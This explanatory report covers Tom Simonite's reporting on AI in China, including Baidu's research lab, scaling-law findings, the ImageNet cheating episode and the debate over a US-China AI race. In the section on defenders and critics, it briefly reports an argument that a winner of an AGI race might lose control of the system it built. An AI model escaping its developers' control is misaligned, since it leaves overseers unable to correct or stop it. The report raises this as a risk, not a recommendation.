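# Tom Simonite's reporting on China's rise in AI: Baidu, the research race and facial recognition

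## Who is Tom Simonite, and what did he report about AI in China?

Tom Simonite is an English journalist and editor in San Francisco who reported on artificial intelligence for MIT Technology Review and then for WIRED. Between 2014 and 2019 he wrote several stories about China's part in the field, covering Baidu, the country's largest search company; a count of Chinese research papers; and the companies that make facial-recognition software. Over roughly the same years, American politicians and newspapers increasingly described AI as a race between the United States and China.

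Simonite studied at Cambridge and Imperial College London, then spent five years writing and editing technology news at New Scientist, according to his MIT Technology Review staff profile, *Tom Simonite*. He later ran MIT Technology Review's San Francisco bureau. He joined WIRED in June 2017, according to *Simonite moves to editing role at Wired* (Roush, 2022). He covered AI there as a senior writer until July 2022, when he began editing the magazine's business stories. The Washington Post hired him as tech companies editor in June 2024, according to *Washington Post hires Simonite as tech companies editor* (Roush, 2024).

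Simonite probably still works at the Washington Post. An undated speaker profile, Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Tom Simonite*, describes him as editing its technology coverage from San Francisco. The Post laid off some of its technology staff in February 2026, but Roush's (2026) *Tech reporter Kelly among Washington Post layoffs* does not mention him.

Colleagues covered many of the same events as Simonite. Will Knight, for one, wrote Technology Review's own story on the 2019 count of Chinese papers. At least seven stories on China are Simonite's:

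- 21 May 2014: Simonite (2014), in *Three Questions with the Man Leading Baidu's New AI Effort*, interviewed Adam Coates, who led research at the laboratory that Baidu had just opened in Silicon Valley.
- 18 August 2015: Simonite, in *Adam Coates, 33*, asked Coates why a Chinese search company needed a laboratory there at all. The piece formed part of Technology Review's list of innovators under 35.
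- 27 June 2017: Simonite (2017), in *The President of Search Giant Baidu Has Global Plans*, interviewed Ya-Qin Zhang about the company's AI spending and its ambitions abroad.
- September 2017: WIRED published "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race". The story, which a college blog reposted in part as WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017), opens with Vladimir Putin telling Russian students that the leader in AI would rule the world. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of press language from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, credits it to Simonite, though with a date in August, before Putin spoke.
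- January 2018: Simonite reported in WIRED that a program from the Chinese company Tencent had beaten Ke Jie, China's champion at the board game Go, despite giving him a two-stone head start. The credit comes from Axios' *Chinese AI isn't beating the U.S. yet — and may never catch up* (2018).
- 13 March 2019: "China Is Catching Up to the US in AI Research—Fast", in WIRED, dealt with an analysis of research papers by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle.
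- 3 September 2019: "Behind the Rise of China's Facial-Recognition Giants", also in WIRED, dealt with Megvii and its rivals.

WIRED's pages for the two 2019 stories were inaccessible, so the later sections cover the research data, company filings and official records behind them.

### Deep learning

Most of these stories concern deep learning, which means training software made of many layers of simple connected units on large amounts of data, so that it learns patterns without hand-written rules. Each connection has a numerical strength. In the most common form of training, the software takes in an example, such as a photograph labeled "cat", and makes a guess. A procedure then measures the error and slightly adjusts the strength of every connection in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the network can sort pictures that were not in its training data. Coates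 gave Simonite the practical reason for this approach: "I cannot program enough rules into the computer".

Labelling data takes human work, and in 2014 researchers hoped to do without labels. A Google experiment had used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on unlabelled YouTube images until it could pick out cats and faces. At Stanford, Coates had built a larger network, with 10 billion nodes, on 16 machines with graphics chips, where Google had used a thousand machines. He told Simonite that the larger network did not necessarily detect cats any better, and he was wary of the idea that size alone would be enough. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes at least a decade in which deep learning has steadily improved with ever more data and computing power.

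This matters for arguments about countries because people can count and compare the ingredients: data, chips and trained researchers. Zhang was already using the first of these to recruit researchers in 2017, when he told Simonite that the Chinese market offered them "a massive amount of data".

### China's 2017 plan

On 20 July 2017, a few weeks after the Zhang interview, China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina, a group that translates Chinese technology policy, published the English text as *Full Translation* (2017). The plan sets targets in three steps, including monetary targets for the AI industry itself and for related industries.

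| By | Intended standing | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's advanced countries | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | The world's "primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB |

The drafters openly called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted to build China's "first-mover advantage". They also called for two-way transfer of technology between civilian and military users. But they conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and they promised to leave technical choices to companies and promote open-source sharing. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, point out that China's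 technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any target.

American readers noticed the ambition more than the concessions. Two weeks after the release, *China and the US are battling* (2017), a press story on the site of the Washington think tank CNAS, described the two countries as fighting to become the first AI superpower. It compared China's shock at AlphaGo, the Google-owned program that had beaten the best human Go players, to the "Sputnik moment" in 1957, when a Soviet satellite shocked the United States. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* adds that Americans were also uneasy about official Chinese talk of "military-civil fusion", the policy of developing technology jointly for commerce and the armed forces.

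By March 2018 the dispute was over whether China had already caught up with the United States in AI. The investor Kai-Fu Lee said it had. To support his view, Axios cited the Tencent victory that Simonite had reported, although the article's headline took the opposite side. The victory was weak evidence either way, since AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie eight months before it. In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order, the American AI Initiative, to direct federal resources to AI.

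The plan intensified this existing worry. Three weeks before its release, WIRED quoted Peter Singer of the think tank New America in a story that New America's *It's too Late to Stop China From Becoming an AI Superpower* (2017) reproduces in part. Singer thought proposed American legislation would not stop China's progress, because AI, unlike stealth aircraft, was not something one side had and the other lacked.

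### The race framing

Describing AI progress as a contest that either the United States or China will win is what this field of study would call a frame, a choice of what to compare and what to leave out. In 2014 the press often used a different frame. When Baidu hired the Stanford researcher Andrew Ng that May, the San Jose Mercury News described a new front in "Silicon Valley's latest arms race" in its article *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup*. In that race, companies including Google and Facebook were competing over scarce researchers and better online services. The newspaper gave little weight to Baidu's nationality, grouping it with "other major foreign tech firms" that had opened offices in California to find talent.

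Five years later, the competition was between countries. In March 2019, The Star ran an AFP story on the Allen Institute analysis, *Researchers: China is overtaking United States in artificial intelligence*. The story linked a count of academic papers to fears in Washington and Silicon Valley that China was "racing ahead" in driverless vehicles, virtual reality and 5G networks.

Simonite wrote about Chinese AI both before and after the change. In his 2014 interview, he introduced Baidu as a company joining "U.S. tech giants betting big on deep learning". In 2017 he asked Zhang where Baidu was ahead of its American competitors, and Zhang answered that it got new algorithms into products much faster. That September, the headline of his WIRED story mentioned superpowers. Editors usually write headlines, so a headline about an arms race isn't evidence of the reporter's own view.

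Two news stories about different events cannot establish a trend. For *Mainframes*, researchers at CSET tried to measure one. They searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019 for passages describing AI development as a race between governments or companies. The number of articles with such passages grew, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan.

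In *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues then widened the search to 7.9 million articles from 325 US news sources between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. The competition frame appeared 1,702 times, compared with 688 for mass unemployment, 670 for an economic gold rush and 480 for killer robots. Its share of AI coverage again peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled out. WIRED supplied 22 of the cases and Forbes 230. More than 95 per cent of the articles on AI used none of the four frames.

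The researchers looked for "AI" within 20 characters of words such as "arms race", "battle" or "competition", so their figures don't separate rivalry between the United States and China from rivalry between Google and Amazon. Articles with the competition frame mentioned Google more than any other organisation. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 509 of the 1,702 cases, so a good part of the "race" in the data is probably companies promoting themselves. Talk of competition was the most common of the dramatic ways to write about AI, but it was still rare. The figures don't show when the United States and China became the usual competitors.

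### Defenders and critics

The military argument for the framing is that a country that falls behind in AI may lose the next war, or have to give way before it starts. Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that this depends on how easily armed forces can adapt AI from commercial products. If it is easy, the technology will spread quickly and the first country to have it will gain little. If it is hard, the leaders will keep their advantage for longer, and a country that fails to adapt will suffer more.

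According to OODA Loop's *Mutually Automated Destruction*, Chinese forces paraded drones in Beijing in September 2025 that can fly into battle beside fighter jets, and Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme was lagging. Defenders can point to recent cases like this, but Horowitz's argument depends on how fast the underlying software spreads, and one parade is little evidence of that.

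A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center makes both the economic and the security case. It describes AI as a driver of future growth and lists fields in which China is catching up with the United States or has already overtaken it, including facial recognition, financial technology, drones and 5G.

More recent defenders see higher stakes in artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Such a system could help design its successor, which would design a better one, so a small lead might grow until no rival could close it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose the idea, also quote President Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" At a Senate hearing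 in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said much the same.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of a race, even without a real one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. A developer who expects the winner to take everything has a reason to shorten testing, and a rival who sees this has a reason to do the same.

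Rendall and colleagues extend the argument to AGI. They write that at most one side can win such a race, and it may not be the United States. Fear of a sudden shift in power could push states towards war, or towards handing nuclear decisions to machines. The winner might also lose control of the AGI it had built. They want the United States to put safety first, alone and in cooperation with others.

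The effect on politics is easier to document than the effect on testing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects cases in which people used the fear of falling behind to argue against rules. In one, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" at the hearing with Cruz and Cantwell. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the 2023 and 2024 congressional hearings on AI oversight, found that "AI nationalism" was among the assumptions that ran through them. One witness, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia, agreed that something needed to be done but cautioned against adopting China's regulations. These examples show how readily people turned to the comparison with China, but they don't prove that any particular law failed because of it.

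The framing can also hide cooperation. CSET cautions that talk of an arms race may inhibit cooperation, and cites earlier critics such as Heather Roff, who argued in 2019 that the AI "arms race" was not really an arms race. Much of what Simonite reported from his interviews with Baidu fits poorly with the idea of two national teams. The Chinese company had research staff in California, a laboratory head who had come from Stanford, and a mapping partnership with Germany's Bosch.

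Some critics go further and deny that the two countries are in a race at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one critique that calls the US–China race for global dominance "a fiction" promoted almost entirely by people in the West. According to this critique, the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. This is persuasive about AGI but would be wrong about AI in general, since China's own planners wrote of first-mover advantage in 2017. Most of their targets, though, were for industrial growth, which other countries can match without taking anything from China. Only the 2030 goal of becoming the "primary" centre of innovation is limited to one country. On AGI and the more capable systems that might follow it, Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

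## What did Baidu gain from its Silicon Valley lab under Andrew Ng?

Baidu gained a speech-recognition system that it used in its products, and some of the first broad measurements of how deep learning improves with more data. It is harder to show that the lab put Baidu ahead of its American competitors. In self-driving cars, where its executives were most hopeful, Baidu was behind in 2026.

### The launch

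On 16 May 2014 Baidu opened a research centre in Sunnyvale, California, and named Andrew Ng, who had founded Google's deep-learning team, as its chief scientist. According to Baidu's launch announcement (2014), he would lead Baidu Research, which then had three labs: the Silicon Valley AI Lab, the Beijing Deep Learning Lab and the Beijing Big Data Lab. Coates, who had worked with Ng at Stanford, ran the Silicon Valley lab.

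Baidu planned to invest $300 million over five years in the new lab and a development office on the same floor, according to Robert Hof's 2014 MIT Technology Review feature, *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream*. Ng wanted to hire 70 researchers and engineers for the lab by the end of 2015.

Deep learning was making money for Baidu before Ng arrived. Kai Yu's lab in Beijing had put it into voice search in November 2012, and speech-recognition errors fell by a quarter. A similar change cut errors in reading printed text by almost a third. Another of Yu's systems picked the advertisements people were most likely to click, and in April 2014 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that the technology had helped raise revenue and profit.

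Baidu lacked a way to recruit outside China. It had opened a small Silicon Valley lab in 2013, but all of the 30 or so senior engineers and scientists there were Chinese, according to Yong Liu, a former director. Baidu's leaders acknowledged this to Hof. Ng soon attracted people such as Bryan Catanzaro, a former research scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia. Some foreign researchers told the magazine that they had started paying close attention to Baidu only when Ng joined.

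### Coates on the limits of size

Simonite's interview with Coates appeared five days after the launch. Much of it compared supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, with unsupervised learning, in which the software finds patterns without labels. Google's unsupervised network had detected human faces at best 81 per cent of the time, and Simonite pointed out that supervised software could do better. Coates agreed that labels worked when there were enough of them. But people don't need to see a million cats to know what one is, and he expected progress to come from blending the two methods.

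Simonite also asked whether bigger networks would automatically be smarter. Coates thought a small network had no hope of matching people, but his large Stanford network had not clearly beaten Google's at finding cats. He said researchers could now run networks "larger than we know what to do with". At Baidu he wanted to run experiments big enough to show which algorithm changes helped everywhere.

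This was a surprising admission in the week his employer opened an expensive lab, and it is the most useful part of the interview. Over the next three years, Baidu's researchers found a good part of the answer.

### What the lab learned about scale

*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) described a system that recognised English and Mandarin speech. Older systems passed a recording through a chain of separately engineered parts, such as a model of sounds and a model of pronunciation. Deep Speech 2 replaced most of the chain with one network, which converted a spectrogram (a record of the strength of each frequency over time) into letters or Chinese characters. The team trained it on 11,940 hours of English and 9,400 hours of Mandarin. Each training run took three to five days on 8 or 16 graphics chips, and would have taken three to six weeks on one.

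To measure the effect of data, the researchers trained the same English network on random samples of their recordings. It got 29.2 per cent of words wrong with 120 hours of recordings, 13.8 per cent with 1,200 hours and 8.5 per cent with 12,000 hours. They summarised this as a fall in errors of about 40 per cent for every tenfold increase in data, which fits the second increase better than the first. Enlarging a network from 18 million to 100 million parameters (the adjustable strengths of its connections) also reduced its error from 10.6 to 7.8 per cent.

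Labels are probably a large part of why size helped with speech and not with cats. The cat detector had learned from unlabelled images, while every speech clip came with a transcript. Coates's lab had hoped to reduce the need for labels, but its best-known system used an enormous number of them. The team did automate some of the labelling. An earlier network matched long recordings to rough transcripts and cut the recordings into short clips, and a filter removed the bad matches.

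Speech recognition was Baidu's clearest commercial gain from the Californian lab. Deep Speech 2 made fewer errors than paid human transcribers on three of four tests of people reading aloud, but in real background noise it got 21.8 per cent of words wrong, against 11.8 per cent for the transcribers. Baidu ran the Mandarin version on its production servers, and in 2017 its president told Simonite that the American team's speech system was playing a role in the company's product.

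In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), published after Ng had left, Hestness, Narang and colleagues then asked whether the pattern held beyond speech. They took leading networks in four fields and trained them on portions of a dataset, roughly doubling the amount each time. At each step they searched for the network size that made the fewest errors on a fixed set of test examples. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics-chip time.

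In all four fields the results followed a power law:

error ≈ α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α depends on the task and the network, and β is a negative number that sets how quickly the error falls. The last two columns below follow from the measured values of β.

| Task | β | Fall in error with 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times as much |
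| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times as much |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | −0.0656 | 14% | 39,000 times as much |

The tasks use different measures of error, so the rows are only loosely comparable. Hestness and colleagues expected each curve to flatten eventually at some minimum error, because some examples are ambiguous or have the wrong label.

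Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. Two quite different kinds of word-prediction network had almost the same β. This made data and computing power a safer investment than the search for a new design, which in the researchers' words depends on "unreliable epiphany". A company could estimate what a given improvement would cost. The networks also had to grow, though more slowly than the data. For predicting words, ten times the data needed a network about five times as large.

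Before Baidu's work, other researchers had seen power laws in single tasks. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), one of the later papers to build on that work, describes Baidu's results as "strikingly consistent" but points out that they offered no efficient way to choose the right network for a given amount of data. Because Baidu had published the findings, they were as useful to Google as to Baidu. The lab's people also moved on. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Deep Speech 2*, later co-founded the American AI company Anthropic.

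### The ImageNet episode

Another team in Baidu Research publicly embarrassed the company in 2015. Ren Wu, a computer scientist based in California, led the five-member team, which had built a supercomputer with 144 graphics chips. The team entered the ImageNet challenge, an academic contest in which software sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and the lowest error rate wins. An answer counts as correct if the right category is among the software's five best guesses.

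In May 2015, *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) claimed a record error rate of 4.58 per cent. Google had reported 4.82 per cent that February and Microsoft 4.94. The estimated human error rate was 5.1 per cent.

Teams in the contest sent their software's answers to a server, which returned a score, and each team could do this twice a week. The organisers wrote in a notice of 2 June (ImageNet, 2015) that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 47. Over five days in March, the team made more than 40. The organisers ruled that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu to stay out of the contest for 12 months.

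Wu apologised, and Baidu held an inquiry. Chen (2015) reported in *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test* that the company concluded a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed that person. In AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), Wu denied cheating and argued that the limit applied to each person, so five authors could have made about 260 submissions. He admitted making more than ten a week on two occasions, which he called a mistake.

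That reading of the rule is hard to accept. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, an outside analysis, argues that it would reward any team for adding members, and that no other team seems to have read the rule this way. Baidu's team had submitted more often than all the others combined, and five people had no obvious need for 30 accounts.

### How repeated testing flatters a score

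The organisers said a team could benefit from extra submissions by picking whichever of many similar entries scored highest by chance, or by using the test scores to decide what to build next.

The effect of luck is easy to estimate. Suppose a piece of software has a true error rate of 4.6 per cent, and the test set has 100,000 images. Its measured rate will vary a little with the images that happen to be in the set. The typical size of this sampling error is

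√(0.046 × 0.954 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.00066

or about 0.07 percentage points. A single entry is as likely to be lucky as unlucky. But a team that submits 200 independent, equally good entries and reports only the best is reporting its luckiest one, and the luckiest of 200 lies on average about 2.75 sampling errors from the truth. The software would therefore look about 0.18 points better than it is, with a score near 4.42 per cent.

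Baidu claimed a lead of 0.24 points over Google, and luck of this kind could account for three-quarters of it. But a team that kept to the rules could have gained about 0.15 points by picking the best of 47 entries, so breaking the limit would have added only about 0.03 points of luck.

Even these figures are too high, because a team's entries are not independent. Two versions of one network mostly fail on the same images, so an unusually easy test set helps both and the luckiest entry beats the rest by less. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet networks, many from different laboratories. On average, two networks were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the gain from 200 entries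 to roughly 0.11 points. A single team's entries were probably more alike, which would make the gain smaller still.

Using the scores to guide development can potentially bias the result much more. In theory, a team that combines its entries according to their scores can introduce a bias of about √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of images. For 200 submissions this comes to 4.5 points, about as large as the whole error rate. In practice, researchers don't seem to come close to that. Mania and colleagues cite a study in which researchers built a new ImageNet test set and ran existing networks on it. Scores dropped in general, but the networks that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones. Wu's system was therefore probably among the best of its time, although nobody could say whether it was really ahead of Google's.

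The same problem persists with chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a few companies tested many private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 private versions raised the top score by about 50 points.

MIT Technology Review, Simonite's employer at the time, called the Baidu affair machine learning's "first cheating scandal" and referred to such contests as a sport. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence objected to both the alarm and the comparison in *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015). He wrote that Baidu had scaled up existing methods and that even a valid result would have been ordinary work. The magazine had announced the record within two days of an unreviewed paper's release, then announced the scandal. Lawrence thought progress was more like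 a painting, in which a single brushstroke rarely reveals the picture. For him, the real test of an advance was whether others could repeat it.

Lawrence was also inclined to believe Wu, which seems generous given the number of accounts. But he was right that a gap of 0.24 points on one set of photographs was weak evidence of which company was ahead, let alone which country.

### Simonite's interview with Ya-Qin Zhang

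Ng left Baidu in early 2017, and that June Simonite asked the company's president, Ya-Qin Zhang, whether this was a long-term setback. Zhang called it a loss but said Baidu had "a very deep bench of leaders". Even in the United States, more than 60 per cent of its employees had not worked for Ng. By then Baidu had more than 1,700 AI researchers, and the Chinese government had chosen it to run a new national laboratory for machine learning.

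Zhang wanted the American office more for recruiting than for winning American customers. He told Simonite that new PhDs from the best Chinese universities were as good as their American counterparts, but that Baidu also needed "more senior talent" and had to be in California to get it.

He predicted that Baidu's self-driving cars might be in widespread public use before those of its American competitors, because Chinese regulators were more flexible and mayors were offering special areas for testing. He also predicted that the big Chinese internet companies would become global within five or ten years.

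An interview like this is good evidence of a company's plans and how it wanted to be seen, but it can't establish who was ahead. Zhang said that Baidu put new algorithms into products faster than its American competitors, but he gave no figures and could hardly have known Google's internal schedules. Simonite added some of the missing context. Baidu's revenue growth had weakened in 2016, and its reputation had suffered after a student with cancer followed a sponsored search result to a questionable treatment and died. Statements that don't flatter the speaker deserve more trust, such as Coates's remark about the cat detector and Zhang's concession that none of the biggest Chinese internet companies had yet proved itself abroad.

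### Baidu in 2026

Ng was also optimistic about self-driving cars, which he described as "within striking distance" in *Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu* (2016), an interview with the San Jose Mercury News. Ten years later, Baidu has a large robotaxi service, Apollo Go. According to *百度Q3财报* (Yang, 2026), a report on Baidu's quarterly results, the service covered about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter of 2026 and had a presence in 30 cities by October.

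But Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now adds about 50 million autonomous miles (80 million kilometres) each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That is more than twice Baidu's figure. Waymo is open to the public in 14 American cities, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Baidu lists 30 cities, but the difference doesn't mean much because its count includes places such as London, where it is still testing.

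Passenger numbers are harder to compare because the available figures are a year apart. China Daily reported that Apollo Go gave 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about a million a month. Waymo gave 1.5 million in California alone in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Zhang correctly predicted that robotaxis would spread in China, but seems to have been wrong to expect Baidu to stay ahead of the Americans.

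Executives still make claims that outsiders can't easily check. In November 2026, Robin Li said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC* (2026). Testing this would require Apollo Go's crash count and distance driven, and the same figures for human drivers on similar roads.

Zhang also expected many of Baidu's AI services to become bigger than search. In the third quarter of 2026, AI brought in 13.2 billion RMB, or 53 per cent of revenue in the company's main segment. Most of that, 8.2 billion, came from cloud infrastructure, which grew by 94 per cent as customers rented graphics chips. AI applications earned 2.6 billion, about the same as a year before, according to Yicai's *百度集团* (2026). Radar Digital's *Baidu* (2026) reports that online advertising fell by 22 per cent, and total revenue fell by 1 per cent. AI has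 become Baidu's main source of growth, but so far it has only roughly offset the decline of the old business.

Baidu's place among makers of AI models is less clear. In November it released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and its assistant Dazi came first on DeepResearch Bench II, a test of research skills. Both are highlights from Baidu's own results. The number of parameters doesn't show how good a model is, and first place on one test is weak evidence, as the ImageNet episode showed.

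The prediction about going abroad came true mostly for ByteDance, a company Zhang did not name. It launched its video app TikTok outside China a few months after the interview, and by 2021 the app had a billion monthly users. Baidu had hoped to earn half of its revenue abroad by 2020. It now runs driverless taxis commercially in Dubai and is testing them in London and Hong Kong, and in November 2026 it launched Apollo World, an AI model that simulates roads to train its cars for other countries, according to The Express Tribune's *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026).

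## Did China overtake the United States in AI research, as a 2019 analysis forecast?

By most counts it did, and by one count it did so several years earlier than forecast. China now publishes more AI papers than the United States, and more of the widely cited ones. The United States has a narrow lead among the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, and its companies still make the strongest AI models.

Simonite's WIRED story of 13 March 2019 was one of several reports on the analysis, by Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In their headlines, WIRED described China as "catching up", while the AFP story in The Star described it as "overtaking" the United States. The analysis has a cautious title, *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, but the Seattle news site GeekWire gave it at the time as "China to Overtake U.S. in AI Research".

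### How the analysis counted papers

Cady and Etzioni used the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly publications, to examine more than two million AI papers published through 2018. They counted a paper as AI if it came from a journal or conference and the database linked it to the field "artificial intelligence". By this definition, world output grew from just under 5,000 papers in 1985 to more than 143,000 in 2018.

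They used a rough rule to assign papers to countries. An institution was American if its website ended in .com or .edu. It was Chinese if its website ended in .cn or .hk, or if its name contained "China", "Chinese" or one of 11 other words, mostly place names such as Beijing and Wuhan. They credited a paper to a country if at least one author was from there, and counted any paper in Simplified Chinese as Chinese.

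A joint paper counted in full for both countries. Joint papers made up 5.5 per cent of American papers and 5.6 per cent of Chinese papers. Since the same papers were nearly the same share of each country's total, the two totals over the whole period must have been almost equal.

In 2006, China passed the United States in yearly output of AI papers, long before its government's 2017 plan for AI. To better gauge quality, Cady and Etzioni ranked each year's papers by how many later papers cited them, then calculated each country's share of the top 50, 10 and 1 per cent. The American share of the top 10 per cent fell from 47 per cent in 1982 to 29 per cent in 2018, while China's rose to 26.5 per cent.

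### The straight-line forecast

Cady and Etzioni fitted a straight line to each country's last five years of data and extended the lines until they crossed. China would pass the United States in the top 50 per cent in 2019, in the top 10 per cent in early 2020 and in the top 1 per cent in 2025.

The arithmetic for the top 10 per cent is simple:

years until crossing = gap ÷ points by which the gap closes each year

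The gap in 2018 was 2.5 points. To close by early 2020, it would have to shrink by roughly 1.2 points a year if that figure stands for the start of 2018, or about 1.7 points a year if it stands for the middle. These rates are approximate because a fitted line need not pass exactly through the last year's figure. The American share had fallen by 18 points in 36 years, or half a point a year. If it kept falling at that pace, China's share would have to rise by 0.7 to 1.2 points a year.

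Extending five years of data by two more is reasonable. If the gap closed a fifth more slowly than expected, China would pass the United States about six months late. The forecast for the top 1 per cent was riskier because it extended seven years ahead, a longer period than the data behind it covered. The same error would delay that forecast's crossover by almost two years. Extending a straight line also assumes steady change, but China's output of papers had already risen, dipped and risen again since 2006.

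### Doubts about the method

The website rule misclassified papers in both directions. It counted Chinese companies with .com addresses, such as Alibaba, as American. Only 5.2 per cent of American papers and under 2 per cent of Chinese ones had any .com affiliation, so Cady and Etzioni thought the effect was small. Those American papers still made up 1.5 points of the 29 per cent American share, which is a lot when the gap is 2.5 points. The error was probably much smaller than that, because American companies such as Google and Microsoft must have written many of them. The rule also missed American institutions with other addresses, including the Allen Institute itself, whose website ends in .org.

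Cady and Etzioni noticed that Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, was missing from the list of top Chinese institutions, and they suspected a defect in the database. Their own rule for identifying Chinese institutions may have contributed, since Microsoft's website ends in .com and the laboratory's name contains none of the Chinese words they searched for. The omission probably made their figure for China's share a little too low.

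Citations are a noisy measure and slow to build up. The analysis used a copy of the database from 21 February 2019, so a paper from December 2018 had been out for less than three months. Cady and Etzioni used the database's estimated citation counts, but got very similar results when they counted only known citations. They also planned to repeat the work with a measure that identifies the more influential citations. Etzioni told GeekWire that the delay in citations meant the analysis probably understated China's current influence. That is plausible for a country on the rise, but the delay otherwise favoured neither side, because the analysis compared each paper only with others from its own year.

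A more serious problem is that researchers may prefer to cite people from their own country. If they do, China's share of the most-cited papers would rise partly because there are more Chinese researchers to cite one another. Cady and Etzioni left this question for future work.

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, compared American and Chinese research up to 2019 and found that highly cited Chinese papers received 65 per cent of their citations from inside China. China's share of the world's AI papers was far lower, at about 21 per cent in 2020, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025). The comparison is loose because the two studies use different databases, and CSET's includes research in Chinese. The tendency to cite domestic work probably raised China's numbers, but citations from abroad were also increasing,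 though American papers still received more of them.

Kai-Fu Lee, who had said a year earlier that China had already caught up in AI, was now sceptical. He told MIT Technology Review that there was "definitely momentum" but that "the time horizon is farther out". The United States still had most of the world's most influential researchers and was far ahead in best-paper awards at major conferences. Cady and Etzioni had acknowledged the US lead in awards, though they called the committees' choices "somewhat idiosyncratic" and listed Chinese winners from 2012 onwards.

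Lee also asked whether deep learning would exist without two of its pioneers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. This objection is hard to answer by counting papers in the top 10 per cent, because a paper that founds a field counts no more than any of the thousands of others. Zheng Nanning, who directed an AI institute at Xi'an Jiaotong University, had a similar concern. In Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?*, reprinted from Nature in August 2019, he estimated that China needed another five to ten years to match American and British work on fundamental theories and algorithms. China also lagged in chips and in the software tools that researchers everywhere used.

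Etzioni wanted the study to alarm Washington into funding more research and giving visas to AI students and experts. He agreed that open research could benefit everyone, but he asked whether the next Google would be founded in America or in China.

### How the forecasts turned out

The forecast for the top 10 per cent came true, possibly before Cady and Etzioni made it. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*, a later update with data to 2021, found that the United States had a larger share of these papers than China from 2010 to 2015, and that China had the larger share in 2016. CSET merged six sources and used trained software to recognise AI papers, so its set of papers differed from Cady and Etzioni's.

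Other counts put the change later. In CSET's earlier comparison, China's output of papers in the top 5 per cent rose from half the American figure in 2010 to parity in 2019. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* stops at 2022 to allow three years for citations to build up, and China was ahead in the top 10 per cent by then. The Allen Institute's own update, which Etzioni published with Jiangjiang Yang in May 2021, was titled "China is closing in on the US in AI research", which suggests that China had not yet clearly taken the lead by their count.

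These studies used stricter cut-offs than the top 50 per cent. But if China led in total papers from 2006 and in the top 10 per cent from 2016, it very probably led in the top 50 per cent by 2019.

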